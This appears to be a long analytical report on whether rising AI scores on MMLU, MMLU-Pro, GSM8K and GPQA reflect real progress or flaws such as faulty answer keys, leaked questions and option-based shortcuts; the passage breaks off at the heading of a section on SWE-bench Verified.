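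Virology is a better subject for detecting whether a model memorised the answer key, because its official answers are often wrong. Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on the virology questions overall and 93% on the sound ones, so it matched the key on only about 17 of the 57 faulty questions. It would have matched far more if it had memorised the key.

### The ceiling that the errors imply

Subtracting the error rate from 100% gives a ceiling of 93.5%. This is too low, because a perfect solver would still score on some faulty questions. If two options are correct and the key lists one, the solver has about a 50% chance of picking it. If no option is correct, a guess matches the key 25% of the time. Unclear questions are harder to assess, so the table below shows two cases, one where the solver has to guess on all of them and one where it can work out what they all mean.

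| Type of item | Share of MMLU | Points earned if unclear items force a guess | Points earned if the solver can work out unclear items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 93.51% | 93.51 | 93.51 |
| Unclear question | 2.47% | 0.62 | 2.47 |
| Unclear options | 0.44% | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| No correct option | 0.62% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Wrong official answer | 1.42% | 0 | 0 |
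| Ceiling | | about 95.2% | about 97.3% |

A score of 94% would therefore be unremarkable for an excellent model, but one clearly above 97% would suggest that the model had trained on the official answers.

The best score in the first section's table is 90.4%, 9.6 points short of full marks. Faulty items account for between 2.7 and 6.5 of those points, so even the best models were still getting some sound questions wrong. But the uncertainty in that estimate and the effect of the prompt are both larger than the differences between the leading models, so ranking models by their last few points on MMLU is close to meaningless.

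However, errors in the answer key can't explain the rise in scores. The best models scored about 65 points above chance, and memorising every faulty answer would add at most 6.5 points.

### Shortcuts and leaks

The multiple-choice format could explain more of the climb in scores than errors in the answer key do, because the options alone may give away the answer. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on items it hadn't trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, 14 points above chance.

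This doesn't mean that larger models use the same clues when they can see the question. Chandak and colleagues treat 39% as a lower bound on the share of items that can be solved without the question, since a better classifier might find more clues.

Leaked questions are harder to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 did better in subjects where it could more easily predict the text of the questions, which would suggest it had memorised them. It did worse in those subjects. But the questions have been public since 2020, so later models could have trained on them.

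Later attempts disagree. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) compared more than 20 models on contaminated and clean items and found no consistent advantage on contaminated MMLU items. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), which covers 13 benchmarks, concludes that contamination may inflate scores much more than developers have reported. Meta tried to estimate the effect for its own models but gives no figure for MMLU in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). So many questions shared short runs of text with the training data that the method broke down. (Such overlap doesn't prove a leak, since exam questions often reuse textbook phrases.)

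Other researchers changed the questions and looked for a drop in scores. *None of the Others* (2025) replaced the right option with "none of the others", and accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5% of its original level, depending on the model and dataset. Some models may have learned that such an option is rarely correct, so part of the drop may not be due to memorised answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) reworded 100 MMLU questions and found an average drop of 7 points across six models. In that study, GPT-4o scored only 58.8% on the original wording, about 30 points below its published results, so something in the set-up probably lowered the scores.

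*MMLU-CF* (2024) is a new exam in the style of MMLU whose test questions are unpublished. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. Leaks may explain part of the 14.6-point difference, but the new questions may also be harder, so the difference is best treated as a rough upper estimate of the effect of leaks.

The table below combines these results. It uses the earlier formula to estimate the share of questions a model can answer from knowledge, first with a 25% floor for blind guessing and then with a 39% floor for a model that exploits the answer options.

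| | GPT-3 on MMLU | GPT-4o on MMLU | GPT-4o on MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 43.9% | 88.0% | 73.4% |
| Share known, if the model guesses blindly | 25% | 84% | 65% |
| Share known, if the model exploits the options | 8% | 80% | 56% |

Even with the highest figure for GPT-3 and the lowest for GPT-4o, the share of questions the model knows rises from 25% to 56% in under four years. The calculation assumes that the answer options in MMLU-CF are as easy to guess from as those in MMLU, and that models are no more likely to know the questions they could solve by shortcut than the others. Neither assumption is certain, but they would have to be badly wrong for the whole rise to disappear. Shortcuts and leaks can explain a substantial part of the rise in scores, but a large gain in knowledge remains.

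### MMLU-Pro and its refill

Wang and colleagues released MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, in June 2024. They ran eight small models on the original test and dropped the 5,886 questions (42%) that more than four models answered correctly. They added science and mathematics problems from other sources, used GPT-4 Turbo to write extra wrong options, and had experts review the result. The final test has 12,032 questions, and 83% of them have ten options.

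Adding options created new errors. Among the questions taken from MMLU, reviewers found and removed 1,953 options that were marked wrong but were correct. Gema and colleagues report that some of MMLU's original errors remained in the new test.

Scores on MMLU-Pro were 16 to 33 points lower than on MMLU. GPT-4o, the best model when MMLU-Pro launched, scored 72.6%, compared with 88.7% on MMLU. The extra options explain only about 2 points of that 16-point drop, since by the guessing formula a model that scores 88.7% with four options would score about 86.4% with ten. The rest must come from harder questions and more tempting wrong options.

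MMLU-Pro also separated models better. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by about 2 points on MMLU and by 9 on MMLU-Pro. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before answering, its score rose by 19 points on MMLU-Pro but only 1.5 on MMLU, which suggests that the new questions require more reasoning.

By July 2025, Chandak and colleagues had described benchmarks that already seemed close to saturation in multiple-choice form but left more room for improvement when models had to write their own answers. They compared the two formats on tests including MMLU-Pro.

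People who see rapid saturation as evidence of progress can argue that models again reached high scores on MMLU-Pro, a test built to remove MMLU's weaknesses. They can also cite *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of thousands of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For each amount of computation spent on a model's initial training, the study estimated a score that only the top 2% of models would exceed. On MMLU-Pro, the curve fitted to one group of models also held for models released in the following months, up to March 2025. Higher scores went with larger training runs, whereas better preparation for the test alone should have raised scores over time at a given amount of computation.

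Supporters of the weakness reading can reply that MMLU-Pro's law, history, health and philosophy questions all come from MMLU, and that the whole test is public. Larger training runs may also make leaked questions more useful, since the 2023 contamination report found that larger models seemed better at exploiting them. The answer options also give away more than MMLU's did. Chandak and colleagues report that a classifier that never sees the question scores 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. They suspect that wrong options written by a language model are easier to spot.

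The shortcut matters a lot for middling scores. GPT-4o's score of 72.6% implies that it could answer about 70% of the questions without guessing if it guessed blindly at the rest, but only 54% if it used clues in the options. At a score of 90%, the two estimates would be 89% and 83%. Clues in the options therefore can't explain why MMLU-Pro is nearly saturated, and the argument that saturation reflects a weak test has to rely mainly on leaked questions. Zhang and colleagues' result doesn't rule out leaks, because a model can pick up leaked questions during the same initial training that makes it more capable.

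## GSM8K: school arithmetic checked against new questions

Leaked answers matter more on GSM8K than on MMLU, because recalling the answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't show that a model can solve it.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the benchmark and thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of it. In one of their examples, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. Three steps give the number of cookies per person:

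4 × 2 = 8 dozen

8 × 12 = 96 cookies

96 / 16 = 6 cookies each

The calculations are easy, but the solver has to read the word problem correctly and choose the right operations, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. The questions are not multiple choice, so blind guessing scores close to zero.

Human writers composed GSM8K's problems, 1,319 of which form the test. Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems that differ only in superficial details, so that a model couldn't pass by learning a few templates from the training problems.

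### From 34% to nearly full marks

Cobbe and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on the training problems and let them use a calculator. A version with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out its steps, and 5.2% when it gave only the final answer. They extended the trend across model sizes and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80%, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3 had.

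They used this estimate to argue for better methods. Theirs generated 100 solutions to each problem and had a second model, a verifier, pick the one most likely to be right. This raised scores about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

Three years later, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, measured a score of 85.3% for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The model has about 9 billion parameters, roughly a million times fewer than the estimate. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, report that the best accuracy was about 34% when GSM8K came out and later reached 96.8%. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic had left the benchmark out of some recent model releases.

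Better training may have made models far more capable for their size. But the test questions have been public since 2021, so models may also have memorized the answers.

### How a fresh matched test works

A new test matched to the original can help separate these explanations. In the best-known precedent, from image recognition, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

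As in the image-recognition comparisons that Hardt describes, the models kept their ranking on the new test, but their accuracy dropped. In the image comparisons, the newest models lost less accuracy than older ones, and each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new test. If years of tuning against the old test had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had had the most chances to tune. The drop therefore looks more like the result of slightly harder images than of over-tuning.

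Researchers can distinguish the effect of familiarity from a difference in difficulty by writing new questions that closely match the old ones. They can also compare models of similar ability to see which lose more accuracy on the new questions.

### GSM1k and how its makers matched the difficulty

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI paid people about $180,000 in total to write and check new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models. The resulting test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

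Zhang and colleagues estimated the difficulty of a GSM8K problem by counting the calculations in its official solution. Each writer saw three problems with the same number of calculations and wrote a new one to match. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem on which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 remained after this step and a final audit. They dropped another 170 so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, because models tend to do worse with large numbers.

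Nineteen people who hadn't written any problems tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in groups of five, where the other four came from GSM8K. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people also solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.4 from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K, so the new set may be very slightly easier.

A third check used old models that couldn't have been trained on GSM8K, including GPT-2, and found little difference between the sets. GPT-2's result is weak evidence because its largest version solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set.

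### Which models lost points

Zhang and colleagues ran the models between April and July 2024. The table gives the range of drops within each family. A negative number means a model did better on the new problems.

| Model family | Models tested | Drop from GSM8K to GSM1k, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 to 8.0 |
| Xwin-Math | 3 | 3.4 to 6.4 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 |
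| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 |
| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 |

For a model that scores around 80%, a drop of less than about three points is within random error, so a consistent drop across a family of models is better evidence than a drop in one model. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new problems.

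The size of the drop also depends on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues used different worked examples, the drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3 for Llama 3 8B Instruct but grew from 0.5 to 3.5 for one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They report that the general trend across model families stayed similar.

Even the models with the largest drops could solve problems they had never seen. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved half of GSM1k, close to the result for Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Its GSM8K score was too high by several points, but it had learned to do much of the arithmetic.

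### Why the strongest models lost so little

Strong models have less to gain from a leak because they can already solve most of the problems. Suppose that a model solves a share a of the new problems. Suppose also that it has memorised the answers to a share m of the old problems that it couldn't otherwise solve. If both sets are equally hard, then:

drop = m × (1 − a)

Yi-6B-Chat solved 35.7% of GSM1k, 8.0 points below its GSM8K score, which gives an m of 12%. Math-Shepherd, a mathematics model built on a Mistral model, dropped slightly less, by 7.2 points. But it solved 75.4% of the new problems, so its m is 29%, and by this measure it was more contaminated than Yi-6B-Chat.

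GPT-4o solved 92.9% of the new problems, 0.2 points less than on GSM8K, and the random error in that difference is about 2 points either way. It could have memorised up to about 30% of the GSM8K problems it would otherwise have missed without Zhang and colleagues being able to detect it, but that would have raised its score by only about 2 points. The new test can't rule out leaks into GPT-4o's training data, but it shows that they explain very little of its high score.

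Zhang and colleagues doubt that greater care about contamination explains the frontier models' results. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model with no sign of overfitting, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. They think it more likely that strong models learn to solve such problems even if they have seen the test.

### Evidence that models memorised GSM8K

To look for memorised questions, Zhang and colleagues used the same clue as the GPT-3 check on MMLU, that a model finds familiar text easier to predict. They measured how probable each model considered the GSM8K test, piece by piece, and divided by the length of the text:

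average log-likelihood = (1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier pieces)

Here xᵢ is one piece of the text, p is the probability the model gave it, and c is the number of characters. Models that found the test more predictable tended to have larger drops on GSM1k. The rank correlation was 0.36, which is modest. It means that the ranking by predictability accounts for about 13% of the variation in the ranking by drop. (The abstract labels the same number as a squared correlation, in which case the share would be 36%.)

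Several models don't fit the pattern. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although the test wasn't especially predictable to it. It was trained with a reward model, which scores solutions during training, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these scores taught Math-Shepherd the right chains of reasoning without exposing it to the questions. The Llemma models had almost no drop even though the test was predictable to them, and their developers had found a very small number of GSM8K problems in the training data.

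A few leaked questions don't necessarily inflate a model's benchmark score. Developers can also raise the score by training on similar problems or by using the benchmark to choose which version of the model to release, even if no questions have leaked.

Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private to keep its questions out of training data. They promised to publish it in June 2025, or earlier if three open models with separate origins reached 95%. Once a test set is published, newer models' scores on it are a weaker check.

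### GSM-Symbolic: the same problems with changes

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test into templates in which the names and numbers could vary. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions. They also made versions with extra clauses and versions with an irrelevant sentence.

In one problem, a 60-minute call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. The version with one added clause lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. The version with two added clauses also takes 25% off any bill above $10, which brings the total to $18.

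The irrelevant sentences contain details that look useful but don't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table shows average scores for six of the 25 models, in percent. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a long chain of steps before they answer.

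| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

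Changing only the names left scores close to the original ones. Changing only the numbers lowered them more.

Adding clauses to the problems made small models much less accurate and GPT-4o slightly less accurate, but it did not lower o1-preview's accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained another small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one added clause. It then did slightly better on problems with one added clause but worse on problems with two.

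These versions also separate models that GSM8K no longer separates. GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview all scored about 95% on the full GSM8K test, but their scores differed by up to 14 points on the questions with irrelevant sentences.

### Are the drops real?

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models don't reason formally and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. The result for changed names and numbers weakly supports this conclusion, and its statistics are disputed.

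Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact and tested whether its 50 new scores differed from it. For nearly all the models, the difference was statistically significant. They report in their appendix that Ivanova and colleagues (2025) objected that the original score is also only a sample. A test that allows for noise in both scores finds no significant drops, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

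Whether Gemma 2 9B's drop is statistically significant depends heavily on the choice of test. Its score fell by 7.9 points when the names and numbers in the questions changed. If the old and new scores came from two separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be 5.3 points. The drop would then be 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

But that comparison is probably too strict, because the new questions are variations on the same 100. Another approach is to treat the original questions as one more set alongside the 50 new ones and see how unusual the score on it is. Gemma 2 9B's original score is 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the new sets. The figure is 1.5 for Phi-3-mini and almost exactly zero for GPT-4o. Some small models therefore probably did benefit from knowing the original questions. (The new questions also have slightly larger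 answers, which may explain part of the drop.)

Mirzadeh and colleagues also find it concerning that a model's score varies between sets that differ only in names and numbers. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. Chance would produce much of that spread. If a solver had a 79% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the standard deviation of Gemma 2 9B's scores was 3.0. The variation does show that the model sometimes solves one version of a problem and fails another, but a student who makes careless mistakes would do that too.

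Irrelevant sentences lowered scores by far more than noise could explain. GPT-4o scored about 32 points lower than it did on questions with changed names and numbers, and o1-preview scored about 15 points lower. Some models did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same question without the distracting sentence, although a few weaker ones improved a lot.

These drops are harder to interpret as a failure of arithmetic, because the models usually did the sums correctly but misunderstood the question. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, so a model can learn to use all of them. That habit is a weakness in a tool that people use for messy everyday questions. In one failure, o1-preview applied last year's lower prices to a question about what a customer should pay now.

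Both reasoning models in the study date from 2024, and reasoning models have improved greatly since then, so the drops may not be the same size for models from 2025 and 2026.

### The mistakes that remain on clean questions

GSM8K also has faulty questions. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% had serious errors. Vendrow and colleagues at MIT drew 300 test questions at random, gave them to several leading models, and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 badly written questions and corrected the answer to one more. These 27 questions are 9% of the sample, although they report 5% in their introduction.

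One of the removed questions mentions ten stalls of cows and then refers to "the twenty stalls". The answer is 192 cows with ten stalls and 176 with twenty. As in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, people checked only questions that a model got wrong, so the true share of faulty questions may be higher.

The 24 models in the study averaged 10.1 mistakes on the original 300 questions and 5.2 on the 274 that remained after cleaning. Faulty questions therefore caused about half of the apparent mistakes. The rest were genuine, so models that seemed to have saturated the benchmark were still getting simple problems wrong.

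The seven reasoning models in the group averaged 2.0 mistakes on the clean questions, and the other models averaged 6.5. Every model made at least one mistake, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both from January 2025, made only one each. The clean questions are the originals without added distractions, so the result doesn't show whether the newer models would also ignore irrelevant sentences.

Some of the genuine mistakes follow a pattern. One problem asks how many six-seat buses a school needs for 4,422 students. The answer is exactly 737, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated 737 and then rounded up to 738, explaining that there can't be a fraction of a bus. Bus problems usually do require rounding up, but this division has no remainder. Vendrow and colleagues wrote similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, and the model made the same mistake 20% of the time.

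The cleaned set also helps in judging the newest scores. The average model missed about 4.9 of the 300 questions, or 1.6%, because they were faulty. A model that missed faulty questions at the same rate but made no genuine mistakes would score about 98.4% on the original test. The highest score in the first section's table, 99.7%, is above that. The newer model may be better at guessing what a badly written question meant, or it may have learned the official answers, but an estimate from 300 questions isn't enough to tell which.

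### What each design can separate

| Design | What a drop or mistake suggests | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| New questions in the same style (GSM1k) | The model's old score depended partly on familiarity with the old questions | Leaked questions from other ways of over-preparing for the test |
| New names and numbers | The model had learned particular questions or their numbers | Memorisation from slightly harder arithmetic, unless the number sizes match |
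| Added clauses | The model can't reliably carry out longer solutions | Errors in planning the steps from errors in carrying them out |
| Irrelevant sentences | The model is sensitive to wording, or uses every number it finds | A misreading of the question from an inability to reason about it |
| Cleaned questions | The model makes genuine mistakes | Reasoning from memory when the model is right, since the questions are still public |

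The fresh test is the most useful evidence for deciding whether rising GSM8K scores reflect progress or a weak test. The best accuracy was about 34% in 2021, and in 2024 GPT-4o solved 92.9% of new problems of the same kind, so most of the rise must be a real gain in solving short, cleanly worded arithmetic problems. For several smaller models, familiarity with the benchmark probably added between 4 and 8 points to the score. The gain is also limited, because in 2024 even the best models could solve a problem and then fail it when someone added an irrelevant detail.

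## GPQA: science questions written to defeat non-experts

Many of MMLU's questions, which students gathered from free online sources, tested only recall. In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of new questions they had paid specialists to write. They wanted biology, physics and chemistry questions that a clever person with a search engine couldn't answer.

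### How experts wrote and checked the questions

A specialist wrote each question with four answer options. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it and commented on it, and the writer could revise it once before a third expert tried it. Three skilled people from other fields also attempted each question, with unrestricted access to the web. They spent more than half an hour per question on average, partly because they were offered large bonuses for correct answers.

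Pay averaged almost $100 an hour. A rough budget per question is 30 minutes for the writer, 15 for each of the two experts and 20 for each of the three non-experts. That comes to two hours, or about $200. The whole benchmark cost about $120,000.

GPQA has 448 questions, but the standard test for frontier models is a subset of 198 called GPQA Diamond, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). A question qualified for Diamond if most non-experts got it wrong and both experts got it right. It could also qualify if one expert was right and the other had made a demonstrable mistake.

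Because of this design, GPQA is less open than MMLU to the criticism that its questions are shallow. The non-experts scored 34% even with web search, which by the guessing formula corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers. The experts scored 65%, which corresponds to 53%. This large gap suggests that the questions test something specialist training provides. They don't all need long reasoning, though, since an expert may simply know a fact that is hard to find online.

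### From 39% to 96%

| Model | Released | Developer's figure | Independent figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | | 38.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | October 2024 | 65% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-4's score dates from GPQA's release, and Epoch AI independently tested the next four models. The 96.0% comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the 96.3% from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. OpenAI also lists five other recent models, with scores from 92.6% (Claude Fable 5) to 95.3% (Gemini 3.8 Flash).

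OpenAI reports each model's best score across reasoning effort settings, which control how long the model works on a problem. Picking the best of several noisy results inflates scores a little. The effect on Astra seems small, because Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% and 96.1% at two effort settings.

Epoch AI compared the published GPQA scores of eight models from different developers with scores from its own tests. The published score was higher for six models, and the average difference across all eight was 0.7 points. None of the differences was statistically significant. Epoch AI's scores have standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so the comparison could only have detected an exaggeration of about 4 points or more.

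### What a score above the experts means

The experts' 65% score understates what a careful specialist can do, because even people in the same subfield know different things and some of the experts made slips. GPQA reports that in a quarter of the cases where an expert's answer differed from the question writer's, the expert described their own mistake. Counting those answers as correct raises the score to about 74%. The remaining 26% is an upper limit on the share of faulty questions, because some of those disagreements were probably unacknowledged expert mistakes.

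Both human baselines also come from the full collection of questions, although Artificial Analysis quotes them next to scores on Diamond. GPQA selected the Diamond questions partly by whether these same people had answered them correctly. Experts would therefore score well on Diamond, and non-experts can't have scored above about a third, since at most one of the three non-experts who tried each question got it right. DeepSeek-R1's 71.7% on Diamond therefore doesn't show that it had overtaken the experts.

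Astra's 96% is impressive mainly for its breadth. Astra nearly always chose the answers specialists agreed on in three sciences, while skilled people working outside their own field did little better than chance. The score doesn't show that Astra knows more than a specialist about that specialist's subject, and a four-option exam can't show whether a model would help a novice in a laboratory.

### Faulty questions and the last eight mistakes

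The most direct evidence on faulty questions comes from *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). The researchers needed reliable questions to study how people can check AI answers, so they had 20 reviewers, 17 with relevant PhDs, go through worked solutions to all 198 Diamond questions. The reviewers disagreed with the question's author on seven, or 3.5%. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original experts had also doubted the answer.

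The true number may be higher, because the reviewers saw the official answer and a worked solution. They might have disputed more if they had solved each question from scratch.

If seven questions are faulty, a perfect solver marked wrong on all of them would score 96.5%. Astra scored 96.0%, or about 190 correct answers and eight mistakes. Its accuracy on the sound questions could be as low as 95.8%, if it matched the official answer on every faulty question and missed eight sound ones, or as high as 99.5%, if it missed all seven faulty questions and one sound one. Recchia and colleagues did their review before Astra existed, so it can't show where in that range Astra falls.

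A good solver can sometimes answer a faulty question correctly. One GPQA question on quantum computing contains a mathematical error and attributes its operators to the wrong kind of object. A physicist could still find the official answer by checking which option met the conditions required of any valid set of operators. This takes real skill, but a model that does it is partly working out what the question writer meant.

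*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looked for errors statistically, using the same family of formulas as the ability curve in the first section. Its method flags questions on which stronger models converge on an answer other than the official one. The study ranked 19,164 questions from several benchmarks and flagged 874, including six of the 165 from Diamond. A random selection of 874 would have included seven or eight from Diamond, so by this measure Diamond is no worse than the other tests in the pool. But the method can't distinguish a wrong answer key from a wrong option that fools strong models, and only specialists could settle the six cases.

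### How precise a score on 198 questions is

Each question is worth half a point, so Astra's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenAI's table is one or two questions. The usual standard error gives Astra a margin of about 2.7 points either way, but that formula works poorly near 100%. The Wilson interval is more accurate there. For a score s on n questions, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

( s + z²/2n ± z √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

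A score of 190 out of 198 has a 95% confidence interval of 92.2% to 97.9%, and all six models in OpenAI's table score within it. Astra scores 3.4 points higher than Claude Fable 5, the lowest of the six. The standard error of that gap would be about 2.3 points if the two models had answered separate sets of questions. Because they answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question would be more sensitive.

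The same imprecision hides how fast ability is growing. If all the questions are equally hard, the ability formula gives a model's ability relative to their difficulty as ln(s / (1 − s)). By that measure, ability rose by 2.4 units in the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4, and by another 1.2 in the 14 months between Grok 4 and Astra. The pace was the same, although scores rose by 49 points in the first period and only 8.5 in the second.

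But Astra's interval allows anything from 0.5 to 1.9 units for the second gain, even if Grok 4's score is exact. Growth in ability could have slowed by more than half or sped up by more than half. (The calculation also ignores guessing and faulty questions.)

### Clues in the options and leaked questions

Chandak and colleagues note that GPQA's makers took explicit measures to keep the options from giving away the answer. Without such care, the options alone can help a model score well above chance. Chandak and colleagues showed this with SuperGPQA, a larger test that was written with help from language models and has ten options per question. A classifier that saw only the options scored 34%, when chance is 10%. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that three models working without extended reasoning did about as well on SuperGPQA when they weren't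 shown the question. Neither study's result was measured on GPQA itself.

Models also score higher when they can see the answer options. Chandak and colleagues picked 126 Diamond questions specific enough to have one correct answer without the options, and had models answer in their own words. Accuracy dropped by more than 20%. In mid-2025, the best model they tested scored 60%.

They also noticed that when a model can see the options, it usually works out its own answer first, and if that answer isn't among the four, it tries again or goes through the options one at a time. This lets it catch some of its mistakes. It doesn't make the comparison with experts unfair, because they also saw the options when they checked the questions. But when a scientist asks a question of their own, the model has no options to check against, so a score in the nineties probably overstates how often it would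 be right.

Leaks are a bigger worry, because GPQA's questions have been public since 2023. Test questions can enter training data by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained on reworded questions from the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks, and discloses that contamination affected four parts of this material. Other developers could easily make a similar mistake without noticing.

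*VeRA* (2026) provides the nearest equivalent to GSM8K's fresh test. It generated 871 variants of the 198 Diamond questions and tested 16 models on both sets. The models averaged 79.3% on the originals and 79.4% on the variants. The largest drop for any model was 2.3 points, and Kimi K2 Thinking gained 3.5.

If the models had memorised particular questions and answers, they should have done worse on the variants. This evidence is weaker than GSM1k's because language models, rather than experts, checked the answers to the variants, which may have favoured questions that language models find easy. The variants also come from the originals, so a model that had learned the reasoning behind a leaked question could reuse it. *VeRA* doesn't treat the comparison as a test of familiarity.

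Leaks could have raised GPQA scores by some points, but there is no sign that they produced most of the 57-point rise since GPT-4.

### Prompts and providers

The same model can get different scores on even a simple multiple-choice test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular software packages that run GPQA Diamond. The packages use differently worded instructions, and their default temperatures, which control how random a model's output is, range from 0 to 1.

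When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. Those differences weren't statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. The Decoder reported the six-point range without that qualification.

The order of the answer options can also affect scores. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), reordering the options or moving the correct answer changed Diamond scores, mostly by more than 5 percentage points, or about ten questions. Models scored highest when the correct answer always came first.

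Scores also vary with how the software reads the answer. Epoch AI recorded 15% for the model Yi-34B-Chat, below the 25% expected from guessing, because a reply in the wrong format counts as wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's developer claimed 65%, but Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, since developers often don't publish their prompts.

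The company that hosts a model can matter more than any of these, mainly for open models, which any company can run on its own servers. GLM-4.6's scores, for example, varied by about 40 points between hosts, partly because some hosts rejected requests that arrived too quickly.

In one fault that was especially hard to spot, an intermediary dropped the reasoning-effort setting from requests to Amazon's service, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI marked a question wrong if the request still failed after three retries, so its scores measured the host's reliability as well as the model's ability. Hosts were also less reliable with newer models, which evaluators most want to test quickly.

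Hosting faults generally lower scores, so they can make one model look worse than an equally good rival, but they can't explain a score of 96%. The top six models in OpenAI's table are separated by 3.4 points, or about seven questions, and changing the prompt or the order of the answer options can move a single model's score by more than that. Their ranking on GPQA is therefore not a reliable guide to which is best at science.

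Researchers can keep using a saturated test by looking at how models reach their correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tried this on tests in four fields, including GPQA Diamond in science. The researchers took questions that the best earlier models had all answered correctly and kept only the newer models' correct solutions. A language model compared these solutions in pairs, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how well each newer model would do on harder questions. Their prediction error was about a fifth of the error from using benchmark scores alone.

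In science, the error more than tripled when the language model wasn't given the reasoning in the solutions, which the developers of closed models often withhold. The method was also unreliable over time. In mathematics and science, it did no better than benchmark scores in four of ten periods, and it underestimated the first reasoning models in early 2025.

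## SWE-bench Verified: passing the tests and producing usable code

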